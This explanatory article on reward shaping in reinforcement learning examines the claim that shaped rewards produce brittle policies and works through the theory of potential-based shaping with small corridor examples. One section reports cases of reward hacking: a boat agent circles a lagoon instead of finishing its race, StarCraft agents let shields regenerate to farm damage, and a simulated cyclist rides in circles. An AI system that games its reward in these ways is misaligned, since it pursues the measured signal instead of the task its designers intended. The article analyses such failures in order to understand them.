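# Why reward shaping can produce policies that fail when the environment changes

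## What reward shaping is and what it is accused of

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Reward shaping adds extra reward for signs of progress, so that the agent learns faster or in a direction the designer prefers. A robot learning to open doors, for example, might earn a small reward for touching the handle, before it has opened anything. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to B. F. Skinner's work on operant conditioning in the 1930s and to engineers who trained physical robots in the 1990s. In operant conditioning, an experimenter builds up an animal's behaviour by rewarding it.

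Reward shaping has a mixed reputation. One complaint is that it affects behaviour only after a delay and leaves the agent with habits that fail when the environment changes. A very small example introduces most of the terms needed to judge this complaint.

### A corridor of five cells

The example comes from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a book-length overview of the field. The environment is a column of five cells. The agent starts in one of the three inner cells and moves up or down at each step. The episode ends when the agent enters either end cell. Entering the bottom cell, the goal, gives a reward of 1, and all other moves give no reward.

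The state, s, is the cell the agent occupies, and the action, a, is the move it picks. The dynamics, T, determine which state comes next. They are simple here, where "down" moves the agent one cell down, but they can also involve chance, and the agent usually does not know them in advance. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. It can be a list with three entries, as in the corridor, though in most current systems it is a neural network.

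The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so a shorter route gives a higher return. The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s under a given policy. At γ = 0.9, the best policy in the corridor is to go down everywhere, which gives the three inner cells values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, starting with the cell nearest the goal.

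Murphy also considers the extreme values of γ. At γ = 0, only the cell beside the goal has any value, so an agent elsewhere has no reason to prefer one direction. At γ = 1, an agent in the middle cell finds both moves equally good, because it can always turn round later and still collect the full reward. The designer therefore has to choose γ, much as they have to choose the reward.

### Why designers add reward

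The corridor has a sparse reward, meaning one given only on success, and there is a good argument for keeping it sparse. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) quotes the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which advises that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A sparse reward does this because it coincides with the task metric, which is whatever the designer wants done.

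The trouble is that agents learn badly from it. An agent that knows nothing moves at random. Starting beside the wrong end of the five-cell corridor, a random walker reaches the goal first one time in four. If a hundred steps separate the two ends, it does so one time in a hundred. And before the first success there is nothing to learn from. A common learning rule, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate V(s) by an amount proportional to

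r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the next state. If every estimate starts at zero and every reward so far has been zero, the correction is zero too. A thousand failed episodes leave the agent exactly where it began.

Real tasks can be much harder than a long corridor. To win the dungeon game NetHack, a player must descend through a maze of monsters and traps, retrieve an amulet and climb back out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, reports that wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives no usable learning signal. Researchers commonly train on the game's score instead, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

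Shaping in the strict sense keeps the task's own reward r and adds a term F, so that the agent trains on

r′ = r + F

while the designer, as Bahrpeyma puts the definition, still judges it on r alone. In the corridor, F might pay 0.2 every time the agent chooses "down". The agent now gets encouragement from its first sensible move. With γ = 0.9 the best policy also stays the same. From the cell beside the goal, stepping in is worth 1.2. The agent could instead pace between that cell and the one above, collecting 0.2 on every second step for ever, but this is worth only about 0.95.

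If the payment rises to 0.3, the comparison flips. Stepping in is now worth 1.3 and pacing 1.42, so an agent that maximises its reward never enters the goal. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment that Bahrpeyma recalls, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a target and the agent rode in circles collecting the bonus. Murphy gives the hypothetical case of a footballer who earns reward for contact with the ball and so keeps touching it instead of playing to win. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that bonuses repeated at every step can favour long episodes over finished ones. One form of F, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but designers who write bonuses by hand seldom keep to it. Booth and colleagues describe such ad hoc shaping as typically unsafe, meaning that it is likely to change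 which policy is best.

### The charge and its citation

*External Model Motivated Agents* (Bhagat, Lin and colleagues, 2024) dismisses reward shaping in part of a sentence, saying that it has only a delayed effect on the policy and "often produces brittle policies that are highly sensitive to changes ...". The paper is about getting an agent to do its task while also visiting places where a separate model can gather useful data. For example, a mining robot might dig for minerals while keeping a map of where the air is safe for people. The paper favours policies that take a goal, or a code for a learned skill, as an extra input, because changing the input changes the behaviour at once.

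The two complaints are about delay and brittleness. Delay arises because a reward changes the policy only through further training, so how much it matters depends on how long that training takes. The complaint about brittleness needs more evidence. Bhagat and colleagues do not provide it themselves, because their experiment measures how well the second model adapts. They cite only one paper in support, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which they date to 2018.

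Fu and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. A persistent difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same demonstrations, and some of them are shaped versions of the true one. Fu and colleagues argue that shaped reward functions "may not be robust to changes in dynamics", so optimising one in an environment with different dynamics may produce behaviour that is no longer the best for the task. In their transfer experiments, they learn a reward in one environment and then use it to train a policy in another.

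The citation replaces the source's "may not be robust" with "often" and turns a claim about reward functions into one about policies. The first change is ordinary imprecision. The second is more serious, because a reward function can mislead a learner in a new environment even if the policies it produced in the old one are as robust as any others.

Bhagat and colleagues study an agent that keeps learning after the environment changes. A reward that misleads under the new dynamics would eventually give that agent a bad policy, so the distinction may seem minor in their setting. It matters a great deal for an agent that has stopped learning, and their sentence covers both kinds of agent.

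### What exactly is brittle

"Brittle" can describe the trained policy, the reward function, or the match between a reward function and one learning algorithm. The corridor example, with its bonus of 0.2 for choosing "down", can be brittle in all three senses.

If someone swaps the effects of the two actions, so that "down" now moves the agent up, a policy that always chooses "down" will take the agent to the wrong end. The policy therefore fails a frozen-policy test, which runs a trained policy in a changed environment with no further learning. Shaping did not cause this failure, because training on the sparse reward would have produced the same policy.

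*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents trained on standard Atari games on variants that were mostly easier. Even the most robust deep-learning agent lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games, while human players improved on 13. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so agents learn to read the ball's height from the paddle, and they play worse once the opponent stands still. The study is strong evidence that trained policies can be brittle, but it provides little evidence about shaping because it did not compare agents trained with and without it. To attribute brittleness to shaping, researchers need to compare two sets of policies that differ only in their training reward, with both frozen and moved to the same new environment. Experience with robots that run a fixed policy in the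 field is also relevant, though it rarely includes such a clean comparison.

A retraining test keeps the swapped corridor and the old reward but lets the agent learn from scratch, so it tests the reward function. From the middle cell, the two moves to the goal are worth 0.9, since both now require choosing "up" and neither earns the bonus. Pacing between the middle cell and the one above it is worth about 1.05, so a bonus that was harmless under the old dynamics now makes the goal not worth reaching. The sparse reward alone would still have led the agent to the goal after the swap, and so would a bonus for getting nearer to the goal, whichever action that took. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how designers check a reward against the scenarios they have thought of, and then the agent meets a new one, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, where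 optimising the same reward leads to behaviour nobody wanted. Proofs about which policy is best under new dynamics are relevant to this kind of brittleness, as are the experiments of Fu and colleagues.

The third case restores the corridor's original dynamics and keeps the bonus at 0.2, but raises the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99. Stepping into the goal from the cell beside it is still worth 1.2, but pacing forever is now worth nearly 10, so the reward that worked at 0.9 fails at 0.99.

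Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. They define a learning context as an algorithm, its settings and an environment without its reward. A reward function r₁ is overfit to a set of contexts if policies trained on some other reward function, r₂, do worse than those trained on r₁ on the task metric within that set but better across a wider range of contexts. In a grid task about finding food and water, they found reward functions that gave high scores at one discount factor or learning rate and low scores at another. Their definition also allows the environment to vary. When only the algorithm or its settings vary, though, the result is evidence of a fragile design process and doesn't show how the policy or the reward would perform in a changed environment.

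### Reward hacking is a different failure

Many of the best-known stories about shaping involve no change of environment. They are cases of reward hacking, which Dharna and colleagues define as an agent finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. In one of their examples, researchers rewarded teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units. Some of those units have shields that regenerate, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of killing the units. In another of their examples, an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race.

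These agents did badly at the intended task in the environment they had trained in, whereas a brittle policy does well in its training environment and badly in a different one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a similar distinction between reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a stand-in reward and poorly on the true one, and goal misgeneralization, where a deployed agent pursues goals that conflict with those its training objective encoded.

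The distinction is less clear when an agent retrains. Pacing in the swapped corridor is a reward hack, but it did not increase reward under the original dynamics. Dharna and colleagues say much the same about CoastRunners, where the boat would probably not have learned to circle on a track without the lagoon. A hack can therefore count as evidence of a brittle reward function, provided someone has shown that the same reward produced good behaviour in another environment. The circling cyclist and the StarCraft teams do not meet that condition. They show that a badly chosen bonus can spoil the task from the start, but not whether a shaped policy that works will fail when the environment changes.

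## What theory says about shaped rewards when the dynamics change

A designer who adds a bonus usually wants the agent to learn faster but still end up doing the same thing. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a family of bonuses that leave the optimal policy unchanged whatever the dynamics are, so shaping does not by itself make a reward function brittle. But some shaped rewards fail when the dynamics change, and the mathematics shows fairly precisely which ones.

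### The policy-invariance theorem

In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state a score, Φ(s), known as its potential. A natural choice is minus the distance to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a higher-scoring state and a penalty of about the same size for moving back. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this shaping term, F, to any reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

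The quickest proof adds up the shaping rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n steps, all that remains is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the part with γⁿ shrinks towards zero as the run goes on, so the shaped return is

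G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

The agent does not control where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

Klassen (2016) derives the same result one action at a time in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Shaping changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the ranking of the actions doesn't change. The identity also holds for suboptimal policies, which matters because learning algorithms often stop before they reach an optimal one. Müller and Kudenko (2025) state this stronger guarantee as well, that potential-based shaping preserves the whole ordering of policies by return.

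The five-cell corridor gives an example of such a reward. Take γ = 0.9 and set the potentials of the three inner cells to their optimal values, which are 1, 0.9 and 0.81 counting away from the goal, with 0 at both ends. Every move towards the goal now earns exactly 0, including the last one, where the goal's reward of 1 cancels the drop in potential from 1 to 0. Moving up from the cell beside the goal, away from it, earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. Because wrong moves are penalised immediately, the agent can start learning before it first reaches the goal.

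The telescoping sum uses only the states the agent visits, so it holds under any dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states the identity explicitly for all policies and all transition functions. If someone swaps the effects of "up" and "down" in the corridor, F still rewards arrival in a lower cell, and an agent that retrains on r + F learns to choose "up".

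This is true even of a bad or outdated potential. Suppose a new wall turns a high-scoring region into a dead end. The agent may waste a good deal of time there, but no policy gains an advantage in total return from doing so. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, another set of lecture slides, makes the same point about a terrible choice of Φ, which can slow learning and misdirect exploration but leaves the best policy alone. (The effect on speed amounts to a choice of starting values for the learner, and is a separate matter.)

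The guarantee does depend on the discount factor γ, because γ is part of F. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that can go to its destination directly or through a halfway state with potential X. Entering the halfway state adds γX to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts X, which is discounted to γX, so the two shaping rewards cancel. If the designer computed F with γ = 0.9 but the agent discounts at 0.99, the detour adds 0.9X and subtracts 0.99X. With X = 100, the agent loses 9, which can easily deter it from a detour worth taking. Recomputing F with γ = 0.99 fixes the problem.

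Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave γ out of F. This can be harmless, but the theorem no longer covers it. If we double the corridor's potentials to 2, 1.8 and 1.62 and drop γ, stepping into the goal earns 1 − 2 = −1. Pacing between the middle cell and the one beside the goal loses 0.2 and regains it on alternate steps, for a discounted total of about −0.11, so the agent will pace. With γ restored, pacing totals −2, so entering the goal is better by exactly 1, as it is without shaping.

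### Where episodes end

The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes only if the run continues for ever, and most training consists of episodes that stop. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out the consequences. If an episode ends after N steps in state s_N, the shaped return is

G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent's actions affect where the episode ends, so the middle term can change which policy is best. In Grześ's example, one action leads to a final state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another leads to a final state with reward 100 and potential 10. If the starting state has potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the final state with reward 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or roughly 0.1.

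Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, whether it ends at a goal, in failure or at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes where the agent passes through it. Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the shaping reward for the final move instead, but the problem remains because the sum of the shaping rewards then includes the potential of the second-to-last state.

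If the potential is zero at the goal, the last step carries a penalty that takes back the bonuses the agent collected for approaching. An agent that approaches the goal and never enters it also loses those bonuses, but gradually, because γ imposes a small loss at every step spent in high-potential states.

With no discounting (γ = 1), the theorem has further conditions, according to Klassen. There must be a final state that the agent cannot leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy must eventually reach it. Otherwise two policies might both have infinite returns, and comparing them would be meaningless.

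### What "only this form is safe" means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For every bonus not derived from a potential, there is some combination of dynamics and task reward in which the bonus changes the best policy, though it may leave the best policy unchanged in others. A designer who knows nothing about the dynamics or the task reward can therefore rely only on potential-based bonuses, apart from the trivial option of multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

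A designer who knows the dynamics can change the reward much more freely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in one given environment. Roughly, the designer may assign any values to the states, provided that the rewards let the originally best actions achieve exactly those values and make every other action achieve less. The corridor's bonus of 0.2 for choosing "down" is a change of this kind at γ = 0.9. But how much an action achieves depends on where it leads, so the same change can fail to preserve the best policies when the dynamics change, as it did in the swapped corridor.

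Knowing the task's reward also helps, because a bonus that is not potential-based can still carry over to any dynamics for a particular task. Skalse and Abate describe two rewards that are nonzero only for a single action in a single state. The first gives 1 if the agent stays where it is and 0.5 if it moves to a particular other state, and the second swaps these values. The difference between the two rewards, treated as a shaping bonus, is not potential-based. The two still rank policies identically under all dynamics, because the agent can get reward only by taking that one action.

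In the best-known failure, from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), the agent learned to ride in circles. It was not penalised for riding away from the goal, so it lost no reward on the return half of each circle. Klassen quotes them as giving the circles a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

A corridor example shows why the dynamics matter. Reaching the goal is worth 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and every step towards the goal earns a bonus of 0.1. If the agent can advance or wait but never retreat, the bonus is harmless, because waiting earns nothing and advancing is still the best choice everywhere.

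Now let the agent step back. Starting two steps from the goal, it can go forward, back, forward again and so on for ever, which earns

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99² + 0.1 × 0.99⁴ + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03.

Walking straight to the goal earns about 1.19, including bonuses. The same reward that was safe in the one-way corridor now keeps the agent from ever entering the goal.

Parr uses cycles to explain why potential-based shaping works. With no discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero, and differences in potential always do. With discounting, the factor γ in F makes the necessary correction. In the two-way corridor, let Φ be −0.1 times the number of steps to the goal. Starting two steps away, going back and forth is then worth 0.2 in total, and walking to the goal is still worth about 1.19. The difference of 0.99 is exactly what the goal was worth from there before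 shaping.

Neither the bicycle nor the two-way corridor is therefore evidence against potential-based shaping, because both bonuses lie outside the family.

### A shaped reward stored by state and action

Fu and colleagues consider potential-based shaping too, and yet they find a problem with it. The explanation lies in how the reward is written down. They suppose that each action has a certain outcome, T(s, a), and define the shaped reward as a function of the state and the action:

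r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s).

Under the original dynamics, r̂ is identical to r + F. However, r̂ does not take the next state as an input and is instead defined using the old T. If the dynamics change, r̂ still rewards each action according to where it used to lead.

Suppose an agent at junction A can go left to B or right to a dead end. From B it can step into the goal for a reward of 1. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potential Φ be 1 at B and 0 everywhere else. The shaped reward for going left at A is r̂(A, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stepping from B into the goal gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and every other shaped reward is also 0, so the agent correctly goes left.

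If the two exits are swapped, the agent can retrain either on the stored values of r̂ or on r + F, with F recomputed from the state the agent now reaches.

| Choice at A after the swap | Where it leads | Return on stored r̂(s, a) | Return on r + F(s, s′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Dead end | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right | B, then the goal | 0 | 0.9 |

The agent learns to walk into the dead end when trained on the stored reward, but learns to go right when trained on the recomputed one. Both columns use the same potentials, so the failure comes entirely from how the reward was stored.

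The problem gets worse if Φ equals the best values themselves, which here are 0.9 at A and 1 at B. The stored reward for going left becomes 0, and for going right it becomes −0.9. These are the actions' advantages, or how far each action falls short of the best one under the old dynamics. Fu and colleagues show that the simplest version of their learning algorithm, if trained to perfection, recovers exactly this reward. They call such a reward heavily entangled, because the reward for each action depends on how it compares with what the expert would have done in the training environment. An agent retrained on it after the dynamics change mostly learns to imitate the expert's old moves.

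In ordinary reward shaping, a designer who writes F by hand normally computes it from the agent's position after each move, which is the safe version. The stored version arises mainly when a program infers the reward from demonstrations and the designer lets the inferred function depend on the action. It can also arise by hand if the designer rewards an action as a proxy for its result, as with the corridor's bonus for "down".

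### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a reward r′ disentangled, with respect to a true reward r and a set of dynamics, if the best policy for r′ is the same as the best policy for r under every dynamics in the set. The reward r + F(s, s′) is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The stored reward in the junction example is not disentangled even with respect to just two dynamics, those of the junction before and after the swap.

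An inference algorithm may pick up unwanted shaping from the demonstrations, so Fu and colleagues propose making the learned reward depend only on the current state. They argue that such a reward cannot encode the training dynamics. Theorem 5.1 states this formally. Suppose the true reward is a function of the state, r(s), and the algorithm finds a reward r′(s) with the same best policy in the training environment. If the training dynamics meet a requirement called decomposability, then r′ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

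The proof is short. Fu and colleagues study agents that also earn a little for keeping their choices random. For such agents, two rewards give the same best policy only if their action values, Q, differ by an amount f(s) that is the same for every action. Writing out the action values shows that

r′(s) − r(s) = γ · (the average of f over next states) − f(s).

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the right-hand side cannot either. If two actions from the same state lead to different next states, f must therefore be equal at both. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked, in which case f is constant and r′ equals r plus a constant.

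The five-cell corridor fails this test. Each move takes the agent to a neighbouring cell, so the links connect only cells that are an even number of steps apart. The two ends and the middle form one group, and the other two cells form another. Because the groups aren't linked, the reward can contain shaping that no demonstration could reveal. For example, at γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every step from the cells beside the goal and the wrong end, and subtracting 0.9 from every step from the middle cell, changes the discounted total by the same amount for all routes from a given starting cell.

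Now suppose "up" jams in the cell beside the goal and leaves the agent where it is. Choosing "up" there forever earns 1 per step, a discounted total of 10, while entering the goal earns only 2. If the agent had been able to stand still during training, all the cells would have been linked and this failure could not have happened. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest adding such self-transitions.

Theorem 5.1 has two further limits. One is that its argument is secure when actions have certain outcomes, but when outcomes are random, equal averages of f do not imply equal values of f. For example, if every action leads to a completely random state, all states are linked, but all policies are equally good under any reward of the form r(s), so demonstrations reveal nothing about the reward.

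The other limit is that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the agent cannot affect how long it receives rewards. In the corridor, a constant of 1 per step would make the agent pace forever. The problem is again how episodes end. A constant reward c is equivalent to a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, but the potential should be zero in the final state, so the equivalence fails there.

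Theorem 5.2 is the converse. If a reward r′(s, a, s′) is disentangled for all dynamics, it must depend on the state alone. As stated, this is too strong, because the reward r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) satisfies the theorem's condition under all dynamics, with f equal to Φ, but depends on s′. Fu and colleagues' proof uses a three-state example much like the junction, with a reward stored by state and action.

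The theorem is correct for rewards of that kind. Under some dynamics, all the actions available in a state lead to the same next state. If the true reward depends only on the state, those actions are equally good. A reward r′(s, a) that was higher for one of them would create a preference where there should be none, so r′ cannot depend on the action.

The paper's main text contains a similar error. It describes shaped rewards in general, including those that depend on s′, as losing their invariance under some change of dynamics, but its example is again a reward stored by state and action. Citing the paper against reward shaping as a whole relies on the general statement, which Ng and colleagues' theorem contradicts.

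Restricting a reward to the state also prevents it from favouring whichever of two motor commands uses less energy when both bring a robot to the same position. Fu and colleagues' imitation results, with no change of environment, suggest that the effect of this restriction on performance varies a lot between tasks. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, their algorithm scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on the action and 891.9 with a state-only reward. On Swimmer, the scores were 139.1 and 136.4. The standard Half-Cheetah reward includes a penalty for large motor commands, which may explain part of the gap, though Fu and colleagues did not test this.

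This trade-off arises only when a program has to infer the reward. A designer who already has the task's reward can keep its action penalties and add F(s, s′), since the invariance theorem holds for any reward r.

### What demonstrations cannot settle

Reward inference has a deeper problem, which remains even if the learned reward can depend on the next state. A reward affects an agent's choice of action only through its average over the possible next states, so any change to the reward that preserves these averages under the training dynamics leaves behaviour there unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that, for any average rewards one picks under new dynamics, some reward function fits the training environment as well as the true one and yields those averages for every state and action whose outcomes have changed.

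For example, suppose an action in the training environment leads to state B or state D with equal probability, and its true reward is 0. An incorrect reward of 1,000 for reaching B and −1,000 for reaching D also averages 0, so no amount of training behaviour could be used to distinguish the two rewards. If the dynamics change so that the action always leads to B, the incorrect reward gives 1,000 for it.

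A small change in the dynamics is not much safer than a large one. With a 51 percent chance of B, the wrong reward averages 20, and it would average 20,000 if the thousands were replaced with millions. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. On their scale from 0 to 1 for how differently two rewards rank policies, rewards compatible with the same behaviour can be a full 1 apart even if the dynamics differ in only one state.

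They also give an example in which the agent does the opposite of what it should. The training environment is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. The edges wrap round, so the agent never hits a wall. One reward function might give 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right. Another might give −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of the two diagonal ones. Both reverse the signs for squares on the left. Both average 1 for trying to move right, −1 for trying to move left and 0 for trying to move up or down. On a grid that is not slippery, however, an agent trained on the first goes right and an agent trained on the second goes left.

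The problem is simpler if outcomes in the training environment are certain. Before the swap at junction A, going left never leads to the dead end, so a learned reward can give that transition any value and still fit the demonstrations. After the swap, that value determines what the agent does. A designer who writes F by hand avoids this problem because the formula also covers transitions that never occurred in training. A neural network fitted to the transitions that did occur has no such formula. This is a shortage of data, and it would affect a learned reward even if it contained no shaping.

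These worst-case results establish that a misleading reward fits the evidence, but not that a learning algorithm would select it over a simpler one. Skalse and Abate discuss how a preference for simple rewards could help, provided that the true reward is simple too. If the reward cannot depend on the next state, it also cannot be shifted between next states, which gives some support to Fu and colleagues' restriction. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out that demonstrations from several environments with different dynamics would remove some of the ambiguity. Even so, agreement in one environment is weak evidence that a learned reward will work in another.

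### Policies that have stopped learning

All these theorems describe what happens when an agent retrains or replans after a change. For a frozen policy, the invariance theorem has only one direct consequence, and it favours shaping. If a task has a single best policy, agents that learn perfectly will end up with that policy whether they train on the task's own reward or on a potential-based shaped reward. At junction A, both agents learn to go left. If their policies are then frozen and the exits are swapped, both walk into the dead end. The stored reward r̂(s, a) makes no difference here, because it was also correct during training.

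Actual agents can differ in ways the theorem does not cover. A task may have several optimal policies, such as two equally short routes, one of which runs along a ledge. Potential-based shaping leaves both routes optimal, but it can influence which one the agent finds. If the floor later becomes slippery, an agent whose policy was frozen after it learned the ledge route will fall. Shaping might equally well have guided it to the other route.

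Shaping can also limit exploration. An agent whose shaping rewards lead it straight to the goal may see little of the rest of the environment, so its network would get little training on states it could end up in if the dynamics changed. An agent with a sparse reward may explore more widely, but it may also never find the goal and so learn no useful behaviour.

Even a shaping reward that changes the best policy does not necessarily make that policy more fragile. Suppose the designer penalises the agent for walking close to a ledge, and the only safe route is longer. On a dry floor, the shaped agent takes longer to reach the goal than an agent trained without the penalty, so it scores worse on the task metric. If the floor becomes slippery and neither agent is retrained, the shaped agent is more likely to reach the goal.

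## How long a changed reward takes to change behaviour

The delay that Bhagat and colleagues complain of can be as short as a few steps or as long as thousands of episodes.

### From a new reward to a new action

A new bonus has no effect until the agent reaches the state that pays it. The learning algorithm must then raise its value estimates for the states that lead there, and the policy must follow the new estimates. Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms, shows how slow this can be. It applies the temporal-difference correction to its estimates for actions, using a rule that Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, write as

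Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is the learning rate.

Suppose an agent walks along a chain of ten moves, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 on the tenth. All estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the learning rate α is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate. On the first pass, only the tenth state's estimate changes, to 1, because it was still 0 when the agent updated the ninth's. The ninth state's estimate rises to 0.9 on the second pass, the eighth's to 0.81 on the third, and so on. The first state's estimate changes only on the tenth pass, to 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, so the bonus doesn't affect the agent's choice of first move until then.

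Learning rates are usually well below 1. At α = 0.1, the first state's estimate takes just under a hundred passes to get halfway to 0.39. If the agent prefers another route and enters the chain in only one episode in 20, those passes take nearly 2,000 episodes.

Some algorithms, such as actor-critic methods, add a further lag because they keep the policy separate from the value estimates and give it its own learning rate. If such an agent is equally inclined towards two first moves and its policy has a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of entering the chain rises only from 50 to 51 percent when the 0.39 arrives.

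Multi-step returns shorten the delay by adding up several actual rewards before relying on an estimate. The bonus reaches the first state on the second pass with five-step returns, and on the first pass with returns that cover the whole episode. Longer returns also make learning noisier, because they include the effects of every later mistake and chance event.

Stored experience can speed up or slow down an agent's response to a changed reward. Many agents keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If an agent replays a single pass along the chain from last move to first, the bonus reaches the first state without another visit. But the buffer also holds old rewards. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) train a neural network with a buffer of 50,000 transitions. If a designer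 added a bonus of 1 once such a buffer was full, nine-tenths of its contents would still carry the old rewards 5,000 steps later. For a transition the agent makes at a steady rate, the network would then learn from an average bonus of 0.1.

The designer can avoid this by recomputing the stored rewards. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from human preferences, cites an algorithm called PEBBLE that does so. Relabelling is easy if a formula computes the bonus, but if a person gives it by pressing a button, the designer first needs a model that predicts what the person would have pressed.

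### Shaping as a choice of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners to show exactly how potential-based shaping affects learning. The first starts from estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward F. The second starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. If they have the same experiences, they make the same updates.

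To see why, write each estimate as its starting value plus the change so far, D(s, a). The first learner's error after a move is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a).

The second learner's error is

r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a).

Φ(s′) is the same for every action, so it can be moved outside the maximum, which makes the two errors equal. D starts at zero for both learners, and since their errors are equal, it stays equal. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which does not affect the comparison between actions in the same state. The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on that comparison, so the two agents behave alike. Wiewiora extends the result to several related algorithms, including those with a form of multi-step return.

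In the chain, a designer could set Φ to the optimal state values, which rise from 0.39 at the first state to 1 at the tenth. The shaped agent then behaves as if it already had the estimates that would otherwise take ten passes to learn. It still doesn't know which action leads along the chain, because all the actions in a state start with equal estimates, and a wrong action's estimate falls only after the agent tries it. Potential-based shaping therefore can't change the agent's next choice, but it can change what the agent chooses after one informative mistake.

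How well this works depends on the agent's initial estimates. When Φ equals the best values, the best actions earn 0 and the others earn less, as in the corridor. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid. When all estimates started at 1, every action did worse than its estimate, so the agent kept trying all of them. With estimates starting at −1, every action did better than its estimate, so the agent tended to stick with whichever it had tried first. Neither agent converged within 100,000 steps. The agent learned quickly when the estimates started at 0, and the results were steadier when they started up to 0.01 below 0.

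Resetting a neural network's initial estimates is awkward, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential by a constant instead. This adds a fixed amount, b, to every reward except on the move that ends the episode. In their Mountain Car test, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent loses 1 point per step. Of the values of b they tried, only 0 and 1 produced agents that solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the step penalty, did best. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 point per step, values of zero or below sped up learning and positive values left performance close to zero.

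The shift can cause problems when episodes end. On a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, some agents kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time, because the shift gave a large reward for any ending. In theory, all these potentials leave the best policy unchanged, so they differ only in how long agents take to find it.

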